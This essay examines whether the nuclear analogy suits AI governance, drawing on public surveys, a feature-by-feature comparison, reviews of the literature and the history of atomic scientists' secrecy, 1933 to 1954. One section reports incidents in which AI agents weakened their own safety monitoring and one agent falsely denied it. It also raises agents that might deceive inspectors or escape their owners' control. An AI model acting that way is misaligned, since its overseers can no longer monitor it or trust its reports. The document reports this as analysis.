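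The procedure would still be a useful check on nuclear arguments about AI. Someone forecasting whether governments will let inspectors into AI data centres would have to list agreements on chemical weapons, biological weapons and ozone-destroying gases alongside the nuclear ones, and record how each turned out. Someone who argues from the IAEA alone skips this step. The procedure would also rule out some popular comparisons. Hatz notes that people have likened AI to fire, the human brain and first contact with aliens, and first contact has no outcome to record. Forecasters would also lack direct experience of the nuclear case, because almost nobody alive took part in the first attempts to control nuclear technology.

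### Whether people rank AI with nuclear war

In surveys, people rate nuclear weapons as much more dangerous than AI. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 for the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then a research group at Oxford. Each person judged five of 15 global risks. On average, respondents thought harm from AI was almost as likely within ten years as the use of weapons of mass destruction, but expected it to do much less damage. They rated the impact of weapons of mass destruction highest of all 15 risks and that of AI second lowest, just above climate change.

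The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults in April 2023 to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war came first, and AI came last of the five specific causes listed, behind climate change, an asteroid and a pandemic. AI did better in a YouGov poll that year, which let people pick up to three causes.

| Survey | Question | Nuclear | AI |
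|---|---|---|---|
| Center for the Governance of AI, 2018 | Average estimated chance within ten years | 49% (all weapons of mass destruction) | 45% |
| Center for the Governance of AI, 2018 | Average impact, from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic) | 3.04 | 2.29 |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Likeliest cause of extinction, one choice | 42% | 4% |
| YouGov, 2023 | Likeliest causes of extinction, up to three choices | 55% | 17% |

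The gap shrinks from about ten to one to about three to one when people can choose more than one cause. That suggests many people see AI as a lesser threat still worth mentioning, a view they can't express when the question allows only one answer.

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked a separate sample of 2,407 adults about the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, and 59 percent agreed while 26 percent disagreed. The statement asks only for priority alongside nuclear war, so this result doesn't mean the public had come to see AI as equally dangerous. Rethink Priorities warns that people who agree with the statement may not support policies that would give AI comparable priority.

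The same poll asked respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26 percent, the median 15 percent and the most common around 1 percent. Most respondents (68 percent) said they worried about AI little or not at all in their daily lives.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined people's reasons for rejecting the statement. The most common, which 36 percent of them mentioned, was that other priorities mattered more, and climate change came up particularly often. These people objected to the ranking, as one would expect if the comparison with nuclear war had made them less willing to agree. But we can't tell whether it did without testing a version of the statement that leaves out nuclear war.

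These surveys are old for a subject that changes so fast. In July 2026, YouGov found that 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent thought it was advancing too slowly. Someone could think AI is advancing too quickly without thinking it is nearly as dangerous as a nuclear weapon.

### Whether people want nuclear-style rules

Americans support regulating AI by wide margins, but pollsters rarely ask about anything specifically nuclear. In an April 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, 70 percent wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Monmouth University had asked almost the same question in January, also with a drug regulator as the model, and found 55 percent in favour, so the size of the majority is uncertain.

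Polling on weapons treaties is closer to the nuclear comparison. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports that majorities of both Republicans and Democrats wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning the development of AI-powered weapons that can fire autonomously. They supported arms control, but a complete ban resembles the treaties on chemical and biological weapons more than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

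A seven-country experiment gives reason for caution about all such results. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people saw proposed AI rules whose features varied at random so that researchers could estimate how much each feature raised or lowered support. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. If people support nearly any form of AI regulation, majority support for an "IAEA for AI" would be little evidence that they specifically wanted a body modelled on the nuclear agency.

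Polls on racing are just as sensitive to the question asked. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 percent considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Yet *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), which surveyed 2,702 registered voters that April, found that a majority favored stricter rules even when warned that China might take the lead. Many people seem to want both leadership and restraint. On weapons, Gallup found that Americans support AI-enabled weapons for their own military only if other countries develop them first.

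### Whether hearing the comparison changes minds

An experiment on arms races in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey comes closest to testing the effect of nuclear language. Everyone first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, while three other groups each read a short news article. One article quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave a similar warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of the world. Everyone then rated the policies of investing more in military AI and of cooperating with China to avoid the dangers of a race.

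| Article | Agreed with more military AI | Agreed with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 48.5% |
| Stay ahead of China | 47.8% | 45.9% |
| Risk of war (Musk) | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity (Hawking) | 49.7% | 51.2% |

Only the Musk article had much effect. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Center for the Governance of AI, reports that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. This is probably the relative fall in the average score on a scale from −2 to 2. It can't mean percentage points, because the share who agreed fell by only about three points. The share who disagreed changed more, rising from 14 to 20 percent.

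Even this experiment is only indirect evidence about the nuclear analogy. The Hawking article mentioned an automated escalation involving nuclear weapons as something AI might cause, not as something AI resembles. The control group also read about an arms race, so the experiment could not measure the effect of the phrase "arms race", which is the part borrowed from nuclear history.

Changing the name of the technology made no detectable difference to people's answers either. Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents whether society should carefully manage "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", with the term chosen at random.

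The most frightening message may not be the most persuasive. A later study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about risks to jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A nuclear comparison that evokes extinction may therefore be a weak way to rouse the public, though one about arms races or inspectors could work differently.

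A direct test of the nuclear analogy would be easy to build. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) sets out a suitable design, in which people answer questions about AI, read a packet of articles and then answer again. One packet, called "Doomsday", describes severe risks to society, and the researchers included it to check whether a single reading session can shift opinion at all. Researchers could adapt this design by giving one group a text that likens AI to the bomb, a second group the same text with aviation as the comparison, and a third group the text with no comparison. Detecting a five-point shift reliably would take roughly 1,600 people per group, about three times as many as Zhang and Dafoe had.

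## Comparison by features: where AI and nuclear technology are alike and where they differ

Polls and experiments can measure how the nuclear comparison affects people's opinions, but finding out whether AI is like the bomb requires comparing the technologies themselves. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, found ten similarities and ten differences. The equal totals mean little, because counting resemblances can mislead. Thomas Reid, for example, reasoned this way when he concluded that other planets might have inhabitants. People also disagree about how to classify some features. Klyman and Piliero count rapid change as a similarity, while Hatz finds scholars listing AI's speed as a difference.

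Most of the debate concerns ten features. Robots and autonomous weapons have their own column because they are physical objects and, unlike software, can be counted.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | AI models | Robots and autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of possible harm | A city from one bomb, far more from a large war | Disputed, from modest to human extinction | Grows with the number of machines |
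| Dual use | Power and bombs share an industry but need different material | The same model can serve both purposes | Weapons are military, their parts and software often civilian |
| Physical bottleneck | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips, mainly for training | Nothing comparable |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb takes more material | Anyone who has the weights can copy them | Software copies freely, bodies don't |
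| Who builds it | Governments build the bombs | Mostly companies | Both |
| Visible threshold | A test explosion | No agreed line | The machine is visible, its autonomy is not |
| Strategic value | Close to binary | Continuous, perhaps until superintelligence | Continuous |
| Speed of change | Seven years from fission to the bomb, slower since | Months between generations | Fast for software, slower for hardware |
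| Shared demonstration of danger | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None so far | Battlefield use, but no single shock |
| Can act by itself | No | Yes, to a growing extent | Autonomous weapons can, many factory robots can't |

### Danger and the evidence for it

A month after the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, the security researchers Afina and Lewis (2023) objected to its premise. In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, published by the British think tank Chatham House, they wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk posed by AI", whereas nuclear weapons had posed a known and quantifiable existential risk from early on. They thought talk of catastrophe was distracting people from harm that AI already does, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

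That last claim is historically doubtful. Hiroshima showed that one bomb could destroy a city, but it did not show that a war could threaten the species. According to Physics Today, Soviet and American scientists learned only in the early 1980s that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to push temperatures below freezing, which they called nuclear winter. By then the IAEA was more than twenty years old and the NPT more than ten. Governments evidently built the institutions that Afina and Lewis admire without proof of an existential risk. They did have two ruined cities as proof of a smaller catastrophe, and nothing in AI's record compares with that. The sentence about evidence also dates from June 2023, and AI has become far more capable since.

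In *Today's AI Threat*, a 2024 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack agreed that AI needs an urgent response but argued that its dangers resemble nuclear winter more than nuclear war. They meant disinformation, polarising algorithms and fake media, which disrupt whole societies through chains of effects that nobody can fully predict. They also warned that all-or-nothing thinking had driven some of the most dangerous behaviour of the arms race.

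The comparison with nuclear winter describes harms such as disinformation and polarisation well, but it gives little help with policy. Preventing nuclear war would prevent nuclear winter, whereas disinformation and polarisation have no single trigger. The comparison also gives no reason to rule out a sudden disaster caused by AI.

The history of the nuclear winter research may be more useful than the image. Physics Today credits the findings with helping to persuade Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan to end the arms race. If so, scientists can sometimes convince rival governments of a danger without a disaster. A common objection in the works Hatz reviewed is that governments agree less about AI's dangers than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. But McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that even after Hiroshima, a workable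 non-proliferation framework took about 25 years.

A disaster could also turn the public against AI instead of leading to arms control. The think tank CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025) warns that one large AI accident could destroy public trust and stall the industry, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear power. People who want an AI Hiroshima to make governments take the danger seriously might instead get a backlash against useful and dangerous systems alike.

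### Materials, copies and owners

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the most detailed case against copying the nuclear regime. The argument goes like this:

1. The non-proliferation regime is essentially an export cartel for nuclear materials.
2. A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them.
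3. AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, Chinese firms can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.
4. A cartel for AI would therefore buy some time and no more.

The third step contrasts knowledge, which people can copy indefinitely, with nuclear raw materials, which AI Frontiers calls finite and geographically concentrated. But enrichment plants are the scarce input, not uranium, and the knowledge of how to build them has spread too. Chips may even be the better bottleneck on concentration alone. According to AI Frontiers, Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Delay is also not obviously a failure, since it is much of what nuclear export controls have achieved.

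Copying is the more serious problem. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, points out in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that building the bomb never depended on a single secret. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew that determined states could work out the physics. Knowledge spread in both cases, but a state that knew how to build a bomb still had to get the plutonium, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights has the finished product. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that developers cannot contain models whose weights can be downloaded once they are released, and that others can retrain them to bypass their safeguards. Klyman and Piliero add that this retraining is cheap.

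This difference was central to Panda and Christopher LaRoche's 2026 case against the analogy in *Foreign Affairs*. In a passage that Gibbons quotes, they wrote that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. The closest parallel is probably Atoms for Peace, but a country that received a reactor still needed fuel, and its supplier could ask for inspections in return.

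Critics of the analogy are less convincing on dual use. Klyman and Piliero describe "hard lines" between peaceful and military nuclear work, because power stations can run without bomb-grade uranium or plutonium separated from spent fuel. They say that enriching uranium to bomb grade and separating plutonium have no peaceful purpose. France, however, separates plutonium to make fuel for its power stations, and Röhrlich's history of the IAEA suggests that governments drew many of the lines by bargaining. Still, nuclear negotiators had physical quantities to bargain over, such as the percentage of uranium-235. The same AI model that helps chemists design medicines may help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Regulators could try to draw a line between uses instead, but they would then have to monitor the users.

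AI and nuclear technology differ most plainly in who owns them. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. At a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, summarised in a Federation of American Scientists report, several participants said that talk of a new Manhattan Project obscures this difference. Washington cannot rely on secrecy and direct control when it isn't the main builder of AI. Spending also differs, as the report puts the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion.

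In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) say the more urgent work is to govern AI at home before aiming for international frameworks. They say the same was true of nuclear weapons.

Gibbons compares company heads with a president who can order a nuclear launch alone, a likeness the other critics miss, though she is careful about its limits. A launch could kill millions within half an hour, whereas releasing an AI model does harm only later, when people misuse it. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to strike first. A similar check on AI releases seems sensible but would achieve less, because if one company's board blocks a release, a competitor can still publish something similar.

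### Thresholds and speed

AI Frontiers also objects that the value of nuclear weapons depends on whether a state has them at all, since even an old, crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, whose value depends on how well they work.

This is mostly right, though it exaggerates how much simply having the bomb matters. If that were all that mattered, the superpowers would have stopped at a few warheads, but together they still own more than ten thousand. The larger difficulty is superintelligence, which AI Frontiers admits could give its creator a lasting advantage. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* reports that experts and officials regularly compare the invention of nuclear weapons with the possible arrival of superintelligence. Many people who draw the analogy are therefore discussing the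 case that its critics set aside as unproven.

It isn't clear that anyone would recognise an AI breakthrough when it happened. President Truman announced the atomic bomb after Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union did not announce its first test in August 1949. American aircraft picked up radioactive traces from it. As Panda recounts in the roundtable paper, analysts disagreed about whether the traces came from a weapon, and Truman seems to have doubted it for years. An AI breakthrough would leave no fallout to collect. The IAEA can also say roughly in advance how much plutonium or enriched uranium is enough to worry about. Panda sees no good equivalent for compute, because data, training methods and design matter as well.

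Panda also suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment". It could improve step by step while armies and companies adopt it, as they did with electricity and aviation. That possibility weakens the case for a crash programme, which assumes a definite endpoint to reach first, more than the case for regulation, since rules to prevent accidents don't depend on one.

AI changes quickly enough to cause problems for every kind of institution. A treaty that took 25 years to agree would govern models that had been out of use for two decades. Hatz sees a similar problem in the research, suggesting that the most relevant analogy might change faster than scholars can publish. Earlier studies tended to focus on the 1940s, and recent ones on the IAEA, the NPT and arms control.

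### Acting without instructions

The deepest difference may be that some AI systems can act on their own, which the critics' lists cover only briefly. A warhead does nothing until someone uses it or has an accident with it. AI companies now sell agents, models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and these sometimes take steps that nobody asked for.

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A few days later, the company described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

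A reactor can also do what its operators don't want, but engineers can calculate its physics in advance, and it doesn't look for ways around its control rods. Nuclear deterrence assumes that weapons stay under their owners' control, and nuclear inspection assumes that only people will try to deceive the inspectors. Neither assumption is safe for an advanced AI agent, which might escape its owners' control or try to deceive inspectors itself.

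The OpenAI cases show that existing products can act beyond their instructions, so this difference from nuclear technology is already real, though the cases are not evidence that AI will escape human control. Some nuclear experience may still help address the problem. Panda observes that misperception, poor communication and bad incentives did more than the bomb itself to make the Cuban Missile Crisis dangerous, and concludes that AI safety depends on organisations as well as well-behaved models. The OpenAI cases also had an organisational side, since someone at OpenAI wrote the routine instructions and the agents had enough access to interfere with the monitoring.

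### Robots as a separate case

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) complain that AI thinkers mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. IAEA inspectors work inside a country to check that its civilian programme really is civilian. Under arms control treaties, rival states check each other's weapons, sometimes through very intrusive inspections and sometimes entirely from a distance.

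Autonomous weapons suit the second kind better than chatbots do. Inspectors can count drones in factories and warehouses, so a treaty could cap their number as older treaties capped missiles. But most campaigners object to machines that choose their own targets, rather than to the number of drones. Inspectors would struggle to check for that ability, because an army could add it to a remotely piloted drone by changing the software after they leave.

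The 2015 letter's point about materials applies here too, because small armed drones need no rare materials. McNamara nevertheless suggests that governments might begin to agree on norms in narrower areas such as autonomous weapons, since AI as a whole affects almost everything, though in 2024 he thought even that was unlikely. Civilian robots raise more ordinary questions about injuries and defective products, which hardly anyone needs the nuclear analogy to think about.

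### Hatz's defence of an imperfect comparison

Hatz's review of 43 works is the fullest reply to the critics. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language writing that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" and "atoms for peace", then checked the reference lists for more. The review includes only works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear experience. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without properly engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations.

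The works fall into four problem areas:

- **Early development.** These authors study the years from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at control.
- **International security.** These cover races, deterrence and the spread of dangerous technology.
- **Institutions and agreements.** The IAEA appears most often here and attracts the most criticism. Many authors reject copying any single body and expect several overlapping ones.
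- **Domestic safety.** This is the newest group and a fairly optimistic one. Its authors borrow from reactor regulation along with aviation, medicines and finance.

Hatz draws on these works to argue that the analogy can supply concepts, warnings and policy options without AI and nuclear technology being closely alike. The differences can even be useful, because it helps to know that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

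The selection rules weaken this as a reply. Hatz chose people who had already found nuclear history worth using, so the fact that they used it is good evidence about what the comparison is for but not about whether it is worth the effort.

The comparison is also suspect if it counts as useful both when a nuclear policy suits AI and when the policy turns out not to. By that standard, comparing AI with lighthouses would be useful too, because it would show that lighthouse regulation doesn't suit AI. Hatz fairly answers that policymakers already invoke the nuclear analogy, while nobody invokes lighthouses. That is a reason to examine the analogy, but not to accept conclusions drawn from it.

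Each of the three uses can go wrong even if nobody expects a close likeness. A concept can carry a false assumption. Hatz reports that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. Leaders use the phrase anyway, and McNamara thinks this intensifies the competition.

A cautionary lesson from nuclear history applies to AI only if the cause of the original failure is present again. Rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead, according to a study Hatz reviews. This lesson seems to apply to AI, because governments resent such proposals whatever the technology.

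A precedent makes a policy option respectable without making it good. Nuclear history provides precedents for both an international AI monopoly and a national race, which can't both be right for the same government at the same time.

People can draw wrong conclusions from a comparison between AI and nuclear technology even if the comparison holds up despite every difference. They can catch these errors by stating beforehand which difference would invalidate which conclusion.

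| Conclusion | Features it depends on | How well it holds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI deserves priority alongside nuclear war | Scale of harm | Open, and unaffected by copying or ownership |
| Controlling a scarce input will stop dangerous AI from spreading | Bottleneck, ease of copying | Partly for training the largest models, badly after a release |
| Inspectors can separate peaceful work from dangerous work | Dual use, visible threshold | Badly |
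| Whoever gets there first gains a lasting advantage | Binary value, ease of copying | Badly for present AI, open for superintelligence |
| A treaty can cap numbers | Countable objects | Badly for models, better for robots |
| Governments act only after a disaster | Shared demonstration | Doubtful even for nuclear weapons |
| No single person should decide alone | Who builds and releases it | Well, though rivals remain free to act |
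| Developers should report accidents and near misses | Complex systems run by fallible organisations | Well |

Afina and Lewis's point about missing evidence applies only to the first of these conclusions. Their point that software is hard to contain counts against controlling inputs and inspecting for peaceful use, but not against accident reporting. The title of their article is therefore too broad, because what they show is closer to the narrower claim that the IAEA's safeguards won't work for AI.

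### Electricity, biotechnology and aviation

Most critics of the nuclear analogy offer another one, and the replacements deserve the same treatment.

Electricity resembles AI in its generality, private ownership, gradual spread and continuous value. The comparison supports the conclusion that countries will gain more by using AI widely than by inventing it first. It offers little guidance on catastrophe, because people did not fear that electric power would help someone create a plague. Chakravorti (2026), in *Foreign Policy*, rejects the electrical comparison and prefers the nuclear one, citing systemic risks, early brinkmanship and inadequate institutions. A government could reasonably use the electrical comparison for industrial policy and the nuclear one for safety policy.

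Biotechnology is a closer analogy for AI on the features where nuclear technology fits worst. Organisms copy themselves, the same laboratory methods produce vaccines and weapons, and a pathogen spreads without further human direction, although it doesn't pursue a task. Klyman and Piliero propose that AI companies assess risks in secure facilities before a commercial release, much as scientists must before making a pathogen more dangerous. Afina and Lewis instead take the US Food and Drug Administration as their model, with audits and a release in stages. One weakness of that model is that a drug stays the same after approval, while users keep finding new things to do with an AI model.

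The biological precedent is also discouraging in one respect, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no agency to inspect laboratories or enforce its ban. The features that make biology resemble AI, such as easy copying and the lack of a rare ingredient, also make compliance hard to verify.

Aviation is the best guide to frequent, visible failures. Everybody recognises a plane crash as a failure, investigators publish the causes, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which AI Frontiers recommends as a model, sets international standards. This approach suits delivery robots and medical software well, but it works badly for rare catastrophes because regulators have few earlier cases to learn from. It also helps less against people who misuse a system that works perfectly.

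Klyman and Piliero also look to agreements that restrict behaviour rather than technology. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged not to steal intellectual property by hacking, though neither could stop the other from learning to hack. An American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea required each navy to warn the other of dangerous manoeuvres, and governments could adapt it to give notice of large AI training runs. The Outer Space Treaty makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space, which fits a private industry better than anything in the NPT. However, the treaty is not a purely non-nuclear alternative, because one of its main rules bans nuclear weapons in orbit.

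## Case histories of the atomic scientists, 1933 to 1954: foresight, secrecy and calculated risk

Comparing the features of AI and nuclear technology can show where they differ, but not why nuclear history went as it did. To explain that, writers on AI go back to the years when a few physicists foresaw the atomic bomb. They use this period to argue about how far to trust experts, whether scientists can keep dangerous results secret, whether developers should calculate the odds of catastrophe, and what a government can build if it spends enough.

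### Rutherford's "moonshine" and Szilárd's idea

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. *The Times* reported him the next morning as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". The report annoyed Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Nazi Germany for London. By his own later account, he was crossing Southampton Row when he realised that an element that absorbed one neutron and gave off two could sustain a chain reaction, and that this might make atomic bombs possible.

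People who worry about advanced AI often tell this story. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses it in *Human Compatible* (2019) as a warning not to bet against human ingenuity. Ord (2022) concludes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that strong dismissals by prominent experts are much weaker evidence than people might think.

Rutherford's remark was more sensible than it sounds. According to Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he was discussing a new accelerator that fired protons at atoms. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so very few protons cause a reaction. Those few release more energy than they carried, but nowhere near enough to make up for the energy spent on the others, which is still true today. Rutherford's mistake was to generalize from this method to all methods, and he may not even have believed his own claim.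 The historian John Jenkin argues that he deliberately played down atomic energy because he dreaded a new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid that people would unlock the atom's energy before they learned to live in peace. Ord answers, reasonably, that Rutherford's private fears don't make his public statements a better guide, and Rutherford went on making those statements until he died in 1937.

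Szilárd's half of the story is also weaker than it first appears. On his blog, Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein examined Szilárd's 1934 patent and found that it described no bomb and not really a reactor either. Szilárd's main example was a loop between two elements. Carbon would absorb a pair of neutrons stuck together and release a single neutron, then beryllium would absorb the single neutron and release a pair. Each reaction leads to only one more, so k never rises above 1 and nothing can explode. The loop also relied on the paired neutrons, which nobody had observed. In Szilárd's second idea, beryllium turned one neutron into two, but that reaction uses up energy instead of releasing it.

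Wellerstein thinks physicists who ignored the patent at the time were reasonable to do so. Szilárd tried one element after another without success. In December 1938, the same month that chemists in Berlin discovered fission, he told the British Admiralty, which held the patent, that there was no longer much point in keeping it.

The popular version of the story, in which a great scientist's "never" was proved wrong in less than a day, is misleading. Fission, the missing ingredient, was discovered five years later by people who weren't looking for it, and the first reactor came four years after that. But Szilárd was ready when he heard about fission, because he had already thought through what it might mean, and almost nobody else had. This is a good argument for studying a dangerous technology before it exists, but it is little help in judging how far to trust experts who think the technology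 won't arrive.

To judge how much weight an expert's dismissal deserves, we need to know how often experts dismiss technologies that later work and how often they dismiss ones that never do. Suppose they dismiss nine in ten of the failures and three in ten of the successes. A dismissal should then cut the odds of success to a third of what they were, a large reduction. Rutherford's case shows only that experts sometimes dismiss technologies that later work. Ord adds that the history of technology contains many similar examples, but people collect such examples because the experts turned out to be wrong.

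Skeptical experts have also been right. In 1989 most physicists correctly dismissed two chemists' claim to have produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Skeptics were right that this would not happen within twenty years. It seems more useful to ask exactly what an expert has ruled out than to generalize from such cases. Rutherford had a good argument against using protons to release atomic energy but none against using neutrons, and a careful listener could have noticed that in 1933.

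### The attempt to keep fission quiet

When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilárd asked Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University, to keep further work on it secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility. His colleague Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said perhaps ten percent. Rabi replied that a ten percent chance of dying is not remote.

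Szilárd later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down a dramatic possibility, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Ord notes that the same confusion came up at a 2015 AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers thought the conservative assumption was slow progress and safety specialists thought it was fast progress.

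In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart pieced together what happened next from letters and interviews. In early February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group was one of the few able to test whether fission releases new neutrons. He said that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

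The Columbia group had just found the same thing. Szilárd and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, wanted to hold the results back and Fermi didn't, but Fermi agreed to go with the majority. Szilárd's friends then cabled Paris with a proper scheme:

1. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that the date of arrival proved who was first.
2. The journals would delay printing until it was clear that publication would do no harm.
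3. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts in private.

Leading British physicists supported the plan, and a rival laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted that it would work.

Joliot refused, partly because he disliked secrecy on principle, but his group also had practical reasons. As far as they knew, the scheme came from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. If anyone broke the pact, the French would lose the credit and perhaps, as a result, the money for their nuclear power research. They expected the manuscripts to leak to Germany anyway, and American press reports, one of them mistaken, suggested that the secret was already out. On 22 April *Nature* printed their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in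 Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments.

Ord connects this episode with the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can publish, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the consequences. If ten laboratories each have an independent 10 percent chance of publishing, the chance that all ten keep the secret is only about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). AI developers face the same problem. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, but other researchers had built something similar by the time OpenAI released it in November.

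A second attempt at secrecy worked. In the spring of 1940 Szilárd persuaded Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, to delay a paper explaining how a reactor could make what we now call plutonium. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process, apparently without seeing its connection to fission, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on the subject, without any government involvement.

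Weart concludes that scientists can censor themselves if the danger is great enough, and that starting late may be far better than never starting. But most of them changed their minds because of the war. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. In those six months, the German army had defeated France. The 1939 scheme involved much the same sacrifice, and it failed. AI companies that hope to agree on withholding dangerous methods are, for now, closer to the scientists' position in 1939.

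### Graphite and the German programme

The strongest evidence that secrecy mattered concerns graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In early 1940 Fermi and the graduate student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. Szilárd asked Fermi not to publish the result, Fermi lost his temper, and George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, finally asked Fermi to keep it secret.

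German physicists later made the same measurement and got it wrong, probably because of impurities in their graphite. They relied instead on heavy water, which came from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

There are at least two reasons for doubt. Ord points out that Soviet physicists published an accurate figure for graphite in a leading American journal in 1940 and that the Germans don't seem to have noticed. The historian Mark Walker has written that another German physicist traced the error to impurities, and that the army chose heavy water because very pure graphite would have cost too much. If so, the army would have learned little from Fermi's figure.

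Katja Grace examined Szilárd's whole campaign in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that his efforts probably made a delay to the German project more likely, given what anyone could have known. They may have made little difference in the end, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The patent did not keep the technology secret or interest the military. Hatz adds that Grace thought the campaign probably encouraged later censorship and made physicists more aware of where their work was leading.

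This is a modest result for the best-known case of scientists trying to head off a dangerous technology. Szilárd foresaw the danger years ahead, knew the right people and was very persistent. An AI researcher who hopes to do better by keeping quiet would probably have only a small effect, and might never find out what it was.

### What the Soviet spies did and didn't speed up

Secrecy failed most completely against the Soviet Union, a wartime ally. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British civil servant, gave Soviet intelligence a summary of the MAUD report, Britain's study of whether a bomb was possible. The Soviets therefore saw its findings at about the same time as the American scientists, and perhaps slightly earlier. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, later gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet intelligence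 obtained 10,000 typewritten pages in all, by one Soviet estimate.

Secrecy itself also revealed information. Soviet physicists guessed that the Americans were building a bomb when well-known names disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the US government published an official account of the project, then removed from the next edition a sentence about reactor poisoning, the build-up of neutron-absorbing waste that can shut a reactor down. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence and learned that the problem was important.

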